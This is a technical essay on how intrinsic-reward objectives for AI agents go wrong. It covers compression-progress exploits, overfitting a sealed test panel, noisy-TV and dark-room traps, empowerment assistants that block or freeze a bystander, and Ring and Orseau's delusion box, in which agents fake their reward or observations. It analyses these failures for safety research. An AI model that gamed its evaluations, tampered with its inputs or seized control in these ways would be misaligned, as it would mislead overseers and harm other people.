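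Schmidhuber supposes that a person looking at a painting should move their eyes in whatever order gives the most new, quickly learnable compression. Looks replies that an impatient viewer can't follow this plan, because they will keep taking the quick rewards and end up with less in total. He suspects that people get the most satisfaction from works that limit how fast the audience can take them in.

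A machine built to Schmidhuber's design would not have this weakness. He advises designers to avoid discounting future rewards where they can, and has the agent maximise total reward over its expected lifetime. Such an agent would accept years of unrewarded work on an encryption device if it expected to have enough years left to use it.

### Why relearning earns nothing but new puzzles do

Instead of building puzzles, an agent might forget what it knows and learn it again. This gains it nothing on fixed data, just as on a sealed audit. If it compresses the data from 1,000 bits to 400, forgets everything and then learns it again, it earns 600, loses 600 and earns 600 again. Its total is 600, the same as if it had learned once.

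The cancellation is incomplete when the data grow. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, and write $C_t(D)$ for the number of bits that the agent's compressor at step $t$ needs for data $D$. The reward is

$$r_t = C_{t-1}(h_t) - C_t(h_t).$$

One step subtracts $C_t(h_t)$, but the next step adds $C_t(h_{t+1})$, which is the same compressor's figure for a longer history. The difference between them is the cost of the new data to the compressor that first receives them. Write $d_t = C_{t-1}(h_t) - C_{t-1}(h_{t-1})$ for this cost at step $t$. The total reward over $T$ steps is then

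$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = C_0(h_0) - C_T(h_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t.$$

The agent still gains nothing by forgetting, because forgetting raises $C_T(h_T)$, the final compressed length of the whole history. But it does gain by making new puzzles. Each encrypted block adds a million bits to the last sum, while its key reduces the block's share of the final compressed length to 128 bits. The agent therefore gains almost 100 million bits from a hundred blocks.

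The same equation limits the agent's lifetime reward. A sensible compressor can always store new data raw, so it never needs many more bits than the data contain. The reward therefore can't exceed the number of bits the agent has taken in by much more than a constant for the initial compressor. The encryption device yields over 99.9% of that limit. Data from nature normally yield far less, since they contain noise that nobody will ever compress and regularities that the agent already knows. It's therefore hard to see how anything could score much higher than the device, whereas Arbital only asserts that the device would score much higher than art and science.

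### Scoring on data the agent cannot choose

Mittal and Gupta's sealed audit restores the full cancellation by scoring every model on the same test data. A key that opens one block doesn't help a model predict that data, so the agent would gain nothing by building the device.

In the exact version of their theorem, the audit covers an entire distribution of data, but a designer can measure performance only on a sample. Mittal and Gupta therefore work out how much undeserved reward a sample of $n$ items allows. Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the true average loss of a model in state $\theta$, and let $\Delta_n$ be the largest difference between true loss and loss on the sample for any model that the agent could reach. Because the intermediate terms cancel, only the initial and final models matter, and the error on each is at most $\Delta_n$. If $\hat{r}_t$ is the reward measured on the sample,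 then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{r}_t \le \mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T) + 2\Delta_n.$$

The agent's undeserved reward is at most $2\Delta_n$, whether it trains for ten steps or ten million. If there are $N$ possible models and every loss lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\Delta_n \le R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose $R$ is 4.6, roughly its value in Mittal and Gupta's experiments, there are 1,000 possible models, and $\delta$ is 5%. The agent can then get at most about 0.94 of undeserved reward with 512 test items, and at most about 0.09 with a hundred times as many. In Mittal and Gupta's measurements, the error shrank with sample size in proportion to $n^{-0.527}$, close to the predicted $n^{-0.5}$.

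The bound is of little use for a large neural network that could memorise the test items. An agent may be able to overfit the test even if it never sees them. In one experiment, an attacker proposed changes to a model and received only the resulting score on a panel of 200 items. With 8,000 such queries, the apparent progress exceeded progress on fresh data by 3.24, about twice the threshold of 1.64 that Mittal and Gupta had calculated for $2\Delta_n$. This happened in all 20 runs. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because $\Delta_n$ is no longer small once the attacker can fit a model to the panel.

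Simple precautions defeated this attack. Scoring the model on a fresh subsample each time reduced the excess to 1.37, and rounding the scores or releasing a score only once removed it. A larger panel also helped. The attacker succeeded in every run with a panel of 800 items or fewer, and in none with 3,200 or more.

In another experiment, a model alternated between a better and a worse state. It collected a reward of 1.417 because the reward counted improvements and did not subtract setbacks, even though the model's loss rose slightly, by 0.072. Mittal and Gupta verified the core of the mathematics in Lean, a proof-checking program, so any doubts should be about whether the assumptions hold for a real agent.

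None of these experiments let an agent build anything. Even the learner that chose its own practice could pick only from puzzles the experimenters supplied. A general agent that acts in the world might find and alter the test data, which the theorem assumes cannot happen. Mittal and Gupta also warn that their guarantee does not show that the test covers everything the people deploying the agent care about.

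### Whether the fault lies in letting the agent choose

A defender of Schmidhuber's proposal could reply that the encryption device shows only that an agent shouldn't supply the data used to score it. On this view, understanding is still worth having, and the trick stops working once someone else supplies the data.

This is right about the value of understanding. People who care about physics have no reason to care less about it after hearing about the device. But Schmidhuber can't easily give up the agent's freedom to choose its data, because choosing what to learn about is the point of curiosity. His agent decides which box to open next. He writes that his artificial scientists and artists "never stop generating novel & surprising stuff", and he counts it as an advance over earlier methods that his systems look for novelty in patterns they create themselves.

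Forbidding artificial data altogether would not help either, because physicists also build machines to produce data that would not otherwise exist. A particle collider and an encryption device both produce long records that an observer can greatly compress after learning the rule behind them. But the laws that govern the collisions also apply to stars, while each encryption key decrypts only one block.

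A designer could therefore count only the bits that a new rule saves on data the agent had no part in producing, which is close to a sealed audit. That would exclude the keys, but also a board game the agent had invented, or an artificial universe whose laws held across millions of simulations. I am not confident that a designer should want to exclude these, since many mathematicians spend their careers on such things.

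The formula also assumes that every saved bit has equal value, which the reply does not address. Anyone who thinks a bit saved by a law of physics is worth more than one saved by unscrambling zeros is already using a standard other than compression. Schmidhuber does allow for external reward, but adding it may not be enough. At 100,000 bits per second, his estimate for the human brain, the device would give the agent nearly 100,000 units of reward every second, and the external reward for doing something else would have to compete with that. The designer could cap intrinsic reward, so that an agent that reached the cap through ordinary science would not need the device. But scientific discoveries come at irregular intervals, so the device would be a more dependable way to stay at the cap.

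## Rewards for surprise, predictability and control

A reward for surprise can trap an agent watching noise, and a reward for predictability can trap it in a dark room. Compression progress gives no reward in either case. A reward for control also avoids both traps, but the agent may score highest by taking control away from people.

### Reward for prediction error

An agent that wants to learn about its surroundings could look for places where its predictions fail. It takes an action $a_t$ after an observation $x_t$, predicts what it will see next, and receives a larger reward the more wrong it was:

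$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a summary of the observation, such as a short list of features that a neural network extracts from an image. The quantity on the right is the surprisal of the event. If the logarithm is base 2, this is the number of bits needed to encode the event using the agent's model. Programmers often use the squared distance between the predicted and actual features instead, which ranks outcomes the same way if the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

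The agent predicts badly in places it has rarely visited, so the reward draws it there. As its model improves, the reward fades and the agent moves on. This works as long as its prediction errors come from ignorance.

Suppose the agent finds a screen with a single pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. A new corridor might give an error of 0.8 on the first visit, 0.4 on the second, 0.2 on the third, and so on, so the total reward from the corridor can never exceed 1.6. The total from the pixel passes 1.6 on the seventh look and keeps growing without limit.

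Researchers call this the noisy television problem. Even an agent with a perfect model of its world receives an average reward equal to the entropy, or randomness, of what happens next. The degenerate maximum is therefore to find the most random thing within reach and stay with it. Patterns too hard for the agent's model to learn, and events whose causes it can't see, have the same effect as true randomness. Yudkowsky's encryption device, for example, would reward this agent even before producing a key.

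### Curiosity in video games

In 2018 it was still unclear how much this mattered in practice. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two robot simulations and two mazes. The agents never saw the game score, which the experimenters used only to measure how well the agents played.

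The experimenters also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal a lot about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can score well if it receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. With the signal removed, losing a life was just another event, but the agents mostly avoided it anyway because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

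The results depended heavily on the choice of $\phi$. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated their errors. Features from an untrained network with random weights worked surprisingly well, as did inverse dynamics features. The latter come from a network trained to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it, so they tend to retain information about what the agent controls. Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features and in 70% with random features.

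Random play is easy to beat, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, some curious agents did worse. But an agent that gathered experience from 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses without any reward for doing so. In Pong, where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they reached a limit of the emulator, which then began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the players.

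Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score well because game designers arrange their levels to keep showing a successful player something new. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. This explanation limits what the results prove, because novelty and success are much less likely to coincide in a world that nobody designed to be entertaining.

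None of the games contained an obvious noisy television, so the experimenters tested one in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the far end and none elsewhere. Without the television, agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, which slowed learning drastically. Some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently after long training, but the goal's reward gave them a reason to leave the screen that an agent with only curiosity would lack.

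### Paying for learning

The obvious fix is to separate errors that more data would reduce (epistemic uncertainty) from errors that it would not (aleatoric uncertainty). One method trains several models and rewards the agent where they disagree, since models that have all learned that a coin is fair will agree about it. Another estimates how noisy each situation is and subtracts that from the error. Both methods need a lot of experience before they can separate noise from ignorance, and until then the agent is still drawn to noise.

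One can also reward the agent for the improvement in its predictions, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give a recent version. Their agent keeps one network that predicts the next observation and another that predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. Let $\varepsilon$ be the logarithm of the mean squared error. The intrinsic reward is

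$$r_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_{\text{before}}\big] - \varepsilon_{\text{now}}$$

For a random pixel, the two terms are equal on average once the agent has learned that 0.5 is the best guess, so the television stops producing reward. Hou and colleagues use an expected earlier error because the comparison with a single earlier model could be negative even when the agent has learned something. They also prove, assuming simple Gaussian noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the agent gains no information about its environment, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of that gain.

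They tested the method in a simulated task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. Their agent's coverage fell from 76.5% without the noise to 67.0% with it. The coverage of an agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse dynamics features fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Such features should filter out noise that the agent can't influence, but in this task the agent's own action turned the noise on.

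The protection had a drawback, since four of the six rival methods covered more ground than the paper's method when there was no noise. Its lead under noise was also uncertain. The agent rewarded for disagreement between models covered 61.0%, six points less, and with only five runs of each method, that gap is well within the variation between runs.

A three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions gave similar results. When nothing was random, a method that rewards distance from places already visited did slightly better than the learning-progress agent, reaching about 1,276 positions. The learning-progress agent reached the most positions when one wall displayed random pixels (1,434) and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). It also began to score in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its rare rewards, within 20 million steps, whereas a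 well-known prediction-error method needed 50 million. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and they still describe exploration in the presence of noisy televisions as an open problem.

Even a perfect solution would not solve the problem of made-to-order stimuli, since the agent still chooses the data on which it measures its improvement. Because of the logarithm, halving an error of one thousandth also earns the same reward as halving an error of one thousand, so the agent has no reason to reduce large errors rather than trivial ones.

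Another repair is to use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, as in OMNI, a system that Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe. The theory is that the model has learned human ideas of what is worthwhile from its training text. They accept that this works in practice, but doubt whether the tasks a person would learn from are the ones a particular machine would learn from. For a designer worried about degenerate maxima, however, the human standard may be an advantage, though the objective is then no longer simple.

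### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes almost the reverse objective, at least for living things. Under his free energy principle, organisms survive by avoiding surprising states. Free energy is never smaller than the surprisal of an organism's sensations, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprisal low. An organism can lower its free energy by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true.

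Critics reply that an agent could avoid surprise more easily by going to a dark, silent room and staying there, since there would be almost nothing to predict. Hunger does not obviously give it a reason to leave because, as the philosopher Colin Klein points out, someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier and then die.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. A constant signal has zero entropy, but an organism minimises the average of

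$$-\log p(s \mid m),$$

where $s$ is what it senses and $m$ is the model it embodies. Suppose that one animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000 at any given hour, while a cave dweller's model gives it 999 in 1,000. An hour in the dark costs the first animal about 10 bits of surprise and the second about a thousandth of a bit. Friston's agents that predict rich, stimulating surroundings will therefore leave the dark room as soon as they can. His own example of an animal that stays is the troglophile, a creature that evolved to live in caves.

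These expectations also must not simply adapt to whatever happens, or an animal that spent a week in the dark could learn to expect darkness and have no more reason to leave. Evolution is supposed to prevent this by building some expectations in. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the examples of aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration, and treats the dark room as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

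Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, raises a difficulty that later critics develop. If we can attribute any model to an agent, its behaviour will always minimise surprise, so the principle is true by definition. Restricting the models gives the principle content, but it then predicts that animals behave very stupidly. Friston readily accepts that the principle is true by definition. "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", he replies, and he compares this to natural selection, which also sounds circular because the creatures that are here are the ones fit to be here. On his account, the principle describes living systems but does not explain how to build one.

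### Where the goal went

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone made the same point by comparing the theory to behaviourism. B. F. Skinner held that people do what past rewards have reinforced. Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves and make music when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that such activities reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to "I predict that I don't stay in dark rooms". If people dance because they predict that they won't keep still, no behaviour could count against the theory.

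A short calculation shows how elastic the principle can be. Take any utility function $u(s)$ over what the agent senses, and give the agent the model

$$p(s \mid m) = \frac{e^{u(s)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{u(s)}$ over all possible sensations and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of $s$ is then $\log Z - u(s)$. Since $\log Z$ is a constant, the agent that minimises its expected surprise is the agent that maximises expected $u$. The designer can obtain a chess player, a nurse or a maker of paper clips in this way (provided that $Z$ is finite), and the instruction to minimise surprise is the same for all of them. Everything that distinguishes them is in the model. Somebody who wants a safe agent still has to write down what it should expect, which is the original problem of choosing a utility function.

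Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defended the theory against Sun and Firestone in the same year. Their paper, *Controlled Optimism*, explains goals as predictions that the agent holds with high precision, meaning it gives them great weight against contrary evidence. Some of these predictions are innate, such as the prediction of a stable body. Others become precise through habit, and still others are learned from parents and friends. A hungry person in a dark room keeps predicting that they will be fed, and acts to make the prediction true.

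Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by imagining the room with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Few people would stay even then. One could add predictions about friends and hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. For a hermit, an optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. In their view, the theory still relies on the desires it was meant to replace, but calls them optimistic predictions.

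They also point out that people often predict things they hope to prevent. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions worked as goals, this person would drink more to be right, and the friends would encourage them. A defender could say that the person's real, precise prediction is that they will stay sober. That may be so, but then we have to infer the prediction from the behaviour it was meant to explain.

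Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) offer a more substantive reply in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimises surprise over the long term has reason to explore now, because what it learns will help it predict later. This gives the agent a reason to leave the dark room, but only if the world outside affects what it will face in future. An agent that could guarantee itself a dark room for life would have nothing to prepare for. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is, and mention the terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip.

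Not all supporters of the principle accept the optimism reply either. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent which seeks out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in expecting to find one. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents with prior preferences from agents without them, and says these preferences are why a human would leave the room, though a bat might stay. This supports Sun and Firestone's argument that the preferences explain the behaviour. The theory may still be useful for organising research on brains, but a designer who uses it as the objective for a general agent still faces the choice that Thornton described.

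### Surprise minimisers in unstable worlds

One way to keep the objective simple is to let the agent learn its expectations entirely from its own experience. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) did this in *SMiRL* (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning). Their agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has been in and gets more reward the more probable its current state is under that model.

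They placed such agents in environments that change even when the agent does nothing. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, and a player who does nothing soon has a tall, untidy and unfamiliar pile. Clearing rows keeps the pile low and the board familiar, and the agents learned to do this without being rewarded for it. The agents also learned to survive in the shooting game Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over and to escape enemies in a maze.

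Unlike the dark room, these environments have a steady source of disturbance that the agent can resist only by doing something useful. Without the disturbance, the agent would have no reason to act. A stronger agent might also stop the disturbance. For example, a Tetris player that could pause the game could keep the board perfectly predictable for ever, giving itself a stimulus that never changes.

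These successes look less like support for the objective when compared with the results of Burda and colleagues. Agents that sought prediction errors learned to play Breakout, and agents that avoided surprises learned to play Tetris. These nearly opposite objectives both produced competent play because failure in Breakout is predictable, which the first agents avoided, while failure in Tetris is unpredictable, which the second agents avoided. A designer therefore can't rely on either objective without knowing which kind of environment the agent will enter.

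### Empowerment

An agent could instead seek control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of it in 2005 and named it empowerment. Imagine that the agent uses the world as a telephone line. It "sends" a sequence of actions, the world responds, and an observer who sees only the result tries to work out which actions the agent took. The more the result reveals, the more the actions made a difference. For $n$ steps from a state $s$, empowerment is

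$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I\big(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s\big).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the resulting state $S_n$ provides about the actions $A_1,\dots,A_n$. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions, including random ones. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

If the world has no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a large grid might be able to stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west, with any move into a wall leaving it in place.

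| Starting point | Cells after one step | Empowerment | Cells after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The agent therefore moves away from corners and towards open space. It is not drawn to a sealed dark room, because it can do little there, or to random static, because the picture changes constantly but the agent's actions do not affect it. Even without external reward, the agent would avoid dead ends and would value a key, even one it never used, because the key makes more places reachable.

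The first problem with the objective is that the agent values having options but gains nothing from the outcome of any of them. If finishing a task would leave fewer states within reach, the agent will avoid finishing it, as a collector might keep every bottle of wine unopened.

The formula also counts every distinguishable outcome equally. With five actions, there are $5^n$ possible sequences of $n$ actions, so empowerment can never exceed $n \log_2 5$ bits, or about 23.2 bits over ten steps. An agent walking on open floor gets only 7.8 bits, because many different walks end in the same place and it can reach only 221 cells. If the agent has a machine that prints a record of its movements on a paper tape, every sequence leaves a different tape. The agent then reaches the maximum, and nothing else it could build or control would raise its score. A designer can exclude the tape by counting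 only selected features of the world, such as the positions of the agent and certain objects, but the designer is then deciding what is worth controlling.

### Control at other people's expense

With the tape excluded, the agent scores higher by getting real control, and other people often stand in the way. Suppose the agent can push a door or leave it alone, and somebody on the other side bolts it at random half the time. If the door stays shut, either the agent didn't push or the bolt was on, so the result reveals little about the action, and the agent's empowerment is only 0.32 bits. If the agent locks the other person out of the room that contains the bolt, a push always opens the door and empowerment rises to one bit. The agent needs no hostility to do this, because the other person's free choices count only as noise in its calculation.

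Control is useful for many goals, so an agent with almost any objective may seek some of it as a means. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, cite work by Turner and Tadepalli which found that reinforcement learners tend to seek power in the sense of keeping their options open. An agent with an ordinary goal can stop seeking control once it has enough to achieve that goal, but an agent that maximises empowerment has no such stopping point because control is its only goal.

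Several researchers have therefore proposed giving the control to people. Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) developed assistants that maximise a human's empowerment, and Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure, which counts the choices open to another agent. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. For example, an assistant that clears boxes from every doorway will probably help, whichever room the person is heading for.

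These assistants generally use a variant called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information computed for the actions a person is likely to take, rather than the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. On the grid, a person in a corner who picks among the five moves at random has an effective empowerment of 1.37 bits, compared with a capacity of 1.58, because three of the five moves leave them where they are. A person who always walks north would have none, however many other places they could reach. The measure therefore depends on how the designer models people's behaviour as well as on what people could do.

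The earlier studies mostly considered one assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues add a bystander. They call the bystander disempowered if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps weighted less, is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

Yang and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes as their test world. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached. The assistant doesn't see either goal. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and recorded how often the bystander ended up disempowered.

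| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did harm in several ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them back, pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in the gap. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box trapping them because doing so would not have benefited the user.

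That last case shows how much the results depend on the comparison with an assistant that moves boxes at random. Random moves will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so an assistant that did nothing would also count as disempowering. Some of the percentages may therefore measure a failure to help, though that explanation is less plausible when the assistant stands on somebody's goal.

Maximising empowerment did less harm than inferring goals in every row, though the difference was not statistically significant in the first two and was very large in the last. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's prospects assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. Its low figure is only partly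 reassuring, because it may be partly due to a simplification in the assistant's model. The door example suggests that an assistant which correctly predicted the effect of freezing would sometimes find it worthwhile.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which harm must occur. Suppose each action that helps the user at the bystander's expense leaves the bystander worse off by at least $\delta$, and the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the random one by a total weight of at least $\eta$. If the bystander's gains from everything else come to no more than $\epsilon$, the bystander loses overall whenever $\eta\delta > \epsilon$. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, and it can't predict how often an assistant will meet such trade-offs. They are presumably more common in crowded spaces, such as a 5 by 5 grid with three agents.

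The natural fix is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct way to weight them. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

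## Agents that can alter their own inputs

The agents in the previous section got high scores by changing something in the world or by finding a place in it that suited them. An agent can sometimes get the same score more easily by altering its own observations (input tampering). Ring and Orseau use their delusion box to work out which agents would do this.

### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, and the delusion box stands between it and the agent. Every action also has two parts:

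$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle$$

The second part, $a^e_t$, is an ordinary action, such as turning a wheel, and goes to the inner environment. The first part, $d_t$, is a program. The box runs it on the inner environment's observation, $o^e_t$, and passes the result to the agent:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box runs a program that changes nothing. If a thermometer reads 14 degrees, the agent receives 14. If the agent sends the program "add 6", it receives 20, and if it sends "output 20", it receives 20 regardless of the thermometer reading. Neither program makes the room warmer. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to the change.

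The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two parts. It has to learn what the box does from experience, like any other fact about its surroundings, so the equations for the universal agent need no alteration. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and presses buttons. In that comparison, the delusion box is a button that changes the picture on the screen. (Ring and Orseau also study environments that can rewrite the agent's own program, which make survival an issue and belong to a later section.)

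### Four agents and their utility functions

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions. In the table, $m$ is a fixed number of steps and $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history $h$.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on future steps | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal for the next $m$ steps | Overwrites the reward |
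| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Fakes the observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for the next $m$ steps | Replaces everything it sees |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | All on the step $m$ steps ahead | None, apart from occasional use |

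The last utility function rewards the agent for ruling out environments, since $\rho(h)$ falls as fewer of them fit what it has seen. (It gives negative numbers, although Ring and Orseau's general definition asks for numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 1 would fix this without changing any of the agent's choices.)

### Why three of them use it

Let $P$ be the reward-maximising agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from leaving the box alone. By programming the box to output a reward of 1, the agent gets 1 per step if the box is real and at least 0 if it isn't, so its expected reward is at least $P$ per step.

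If it acts honestly, it gets $\bar r$ in a world with a box. In a world without one it gets 1 at the very best. Honesty is therefore worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will certainly use the box once the first figure exceeds the second:

$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{which gives}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that earns 0.5 honestly, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For one that earns 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The threshold is higher for an agent that is already doing well because it has less to gain.

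These figures are upper limits, because every assumption in the calculation favours honesty. The calculation also leaves out the option of trying the box once and giving up if nothing happens. Suppose an agent that earns 0.9 per step has 100 steps left, and one trial settles whether the box works. If the trial succeeds, the agent earns a total of 100. If it fails, the agent earns nothing for that step and 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 over the rest, compared with 90 for never trying. The trial is worthwhile if $P$ exceeds 0.9/10.9, or about 0.08. A universal agent takes the option of giving up into account, since its equations include what it would do after each result.

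Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour to human drug use, but point out that the agent keeps its ability to reason and perceive the world. It needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged.

**The goal-seeking agent.** Suppose an agent's goal is to receive a three-symbol message confirming that a parcel has arrived. Delivering the parcel takes ten steps, but the agent can program the box to produce the message in three. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so faking the message is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$ and honest work at most $2^{-10}$. Faking is better if

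$$P > \frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-3}} = 2^{-7} = \frac{1}{128}.$$

The agent will therefore fake the message even if it thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the box exists. In general, the threshold probability is $2^{|o^+| - l}$, where $|o^+|$ is the length of the shortest string of observations that meets the goal and $l$ is the number of honest steps. Each extra honest step halves the threshold. If honest work is as quick as faking, the threshold rises to 1 and the box offers no advantage.

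Much of this is due to impatience. If each step reduced the value of success by 1%, the same calculation would give a threshold of $0.99^7$, or about 0.93. A goal-seeking agent with a long task and a steep discount is prone to delusion, but a patient one is not obviously more prone to it than the reward-maximiser.

The prediction-seeking agent loses a point whenever it predicts an observation wrongly. A good predictor makes about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned an environment $q$ of weight $\rho(q)$. If there are only two possible observations, the agent predicts the one that environments with more total weight predict, so each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight.

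As an invented example, suppose that all the worlds containing a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, and that the actual world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. On Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent needs about 20 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box, but about 1,000 to learn everything else about its world. Once it believes in the box, it can program the box to output zeros forever, predict zeros and never be wrong again.

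The reward-maximiser could keep observing the world while receiving its false reward. The predictor, however, scores best by blocking all real observations, because any of them might surprise it. This has the same effect as the dark room in the previous section, but the predictor doesn't have to go anywhere.

The same trick works on other objectives. An agent that measures empowerment by its observations could program the box to display a different picture for each action. Its actions would then fully determine its observations, as they did with the printed paper tape, and it would get the maximum score without controlling anything else.

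### Why the knowledge-seeking agent declines

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from reading its own messages. If it tells the box to output a run of zeros, every environment that contains a working box predicts those zeros, so seeing them rules none of these environments out. With the numbers above, using the box cannot reduce $\rho(h)$ below $2^{-20}$, but studying the inner environment can reduce it towards $2^{-1000}$.

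Once the agent is sure that the box exists and knows how it works, it can never learn more by altering an observation than by leaving it alone. If the box's program adds 6 to a thermometer reading, the agent learns exactly as much as it would from the original reading, and if the program rounds the reading to the nearest 10, the agent learns less.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box. A few trials may be worthwhile to find out what the box does. Their argument concerns an ideal version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

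The agent's restraint also depends on the box running a deterministic program. If the box produced random bits, each bit would halve $\rho(h)$, so twenty bits would reduce it by a factor of about a million. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that agents with this utility function can become "hooked on noise". Later work on knowledge-seeking changes the function to prevent this.

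### How strong the argument is

Ring and Orseau deliberately call their results "statements" and "arguments", not theorems and proofs. The biggest gap is an assumption, made in a footnote, that the agent has already explored its environment and believes in the box as firmly as the argument requires. This matters for the predictor because, if it never sends the box a program, worlds without a box may fit its observations just as well, and then no number of mistakes will convince it that the box exists.

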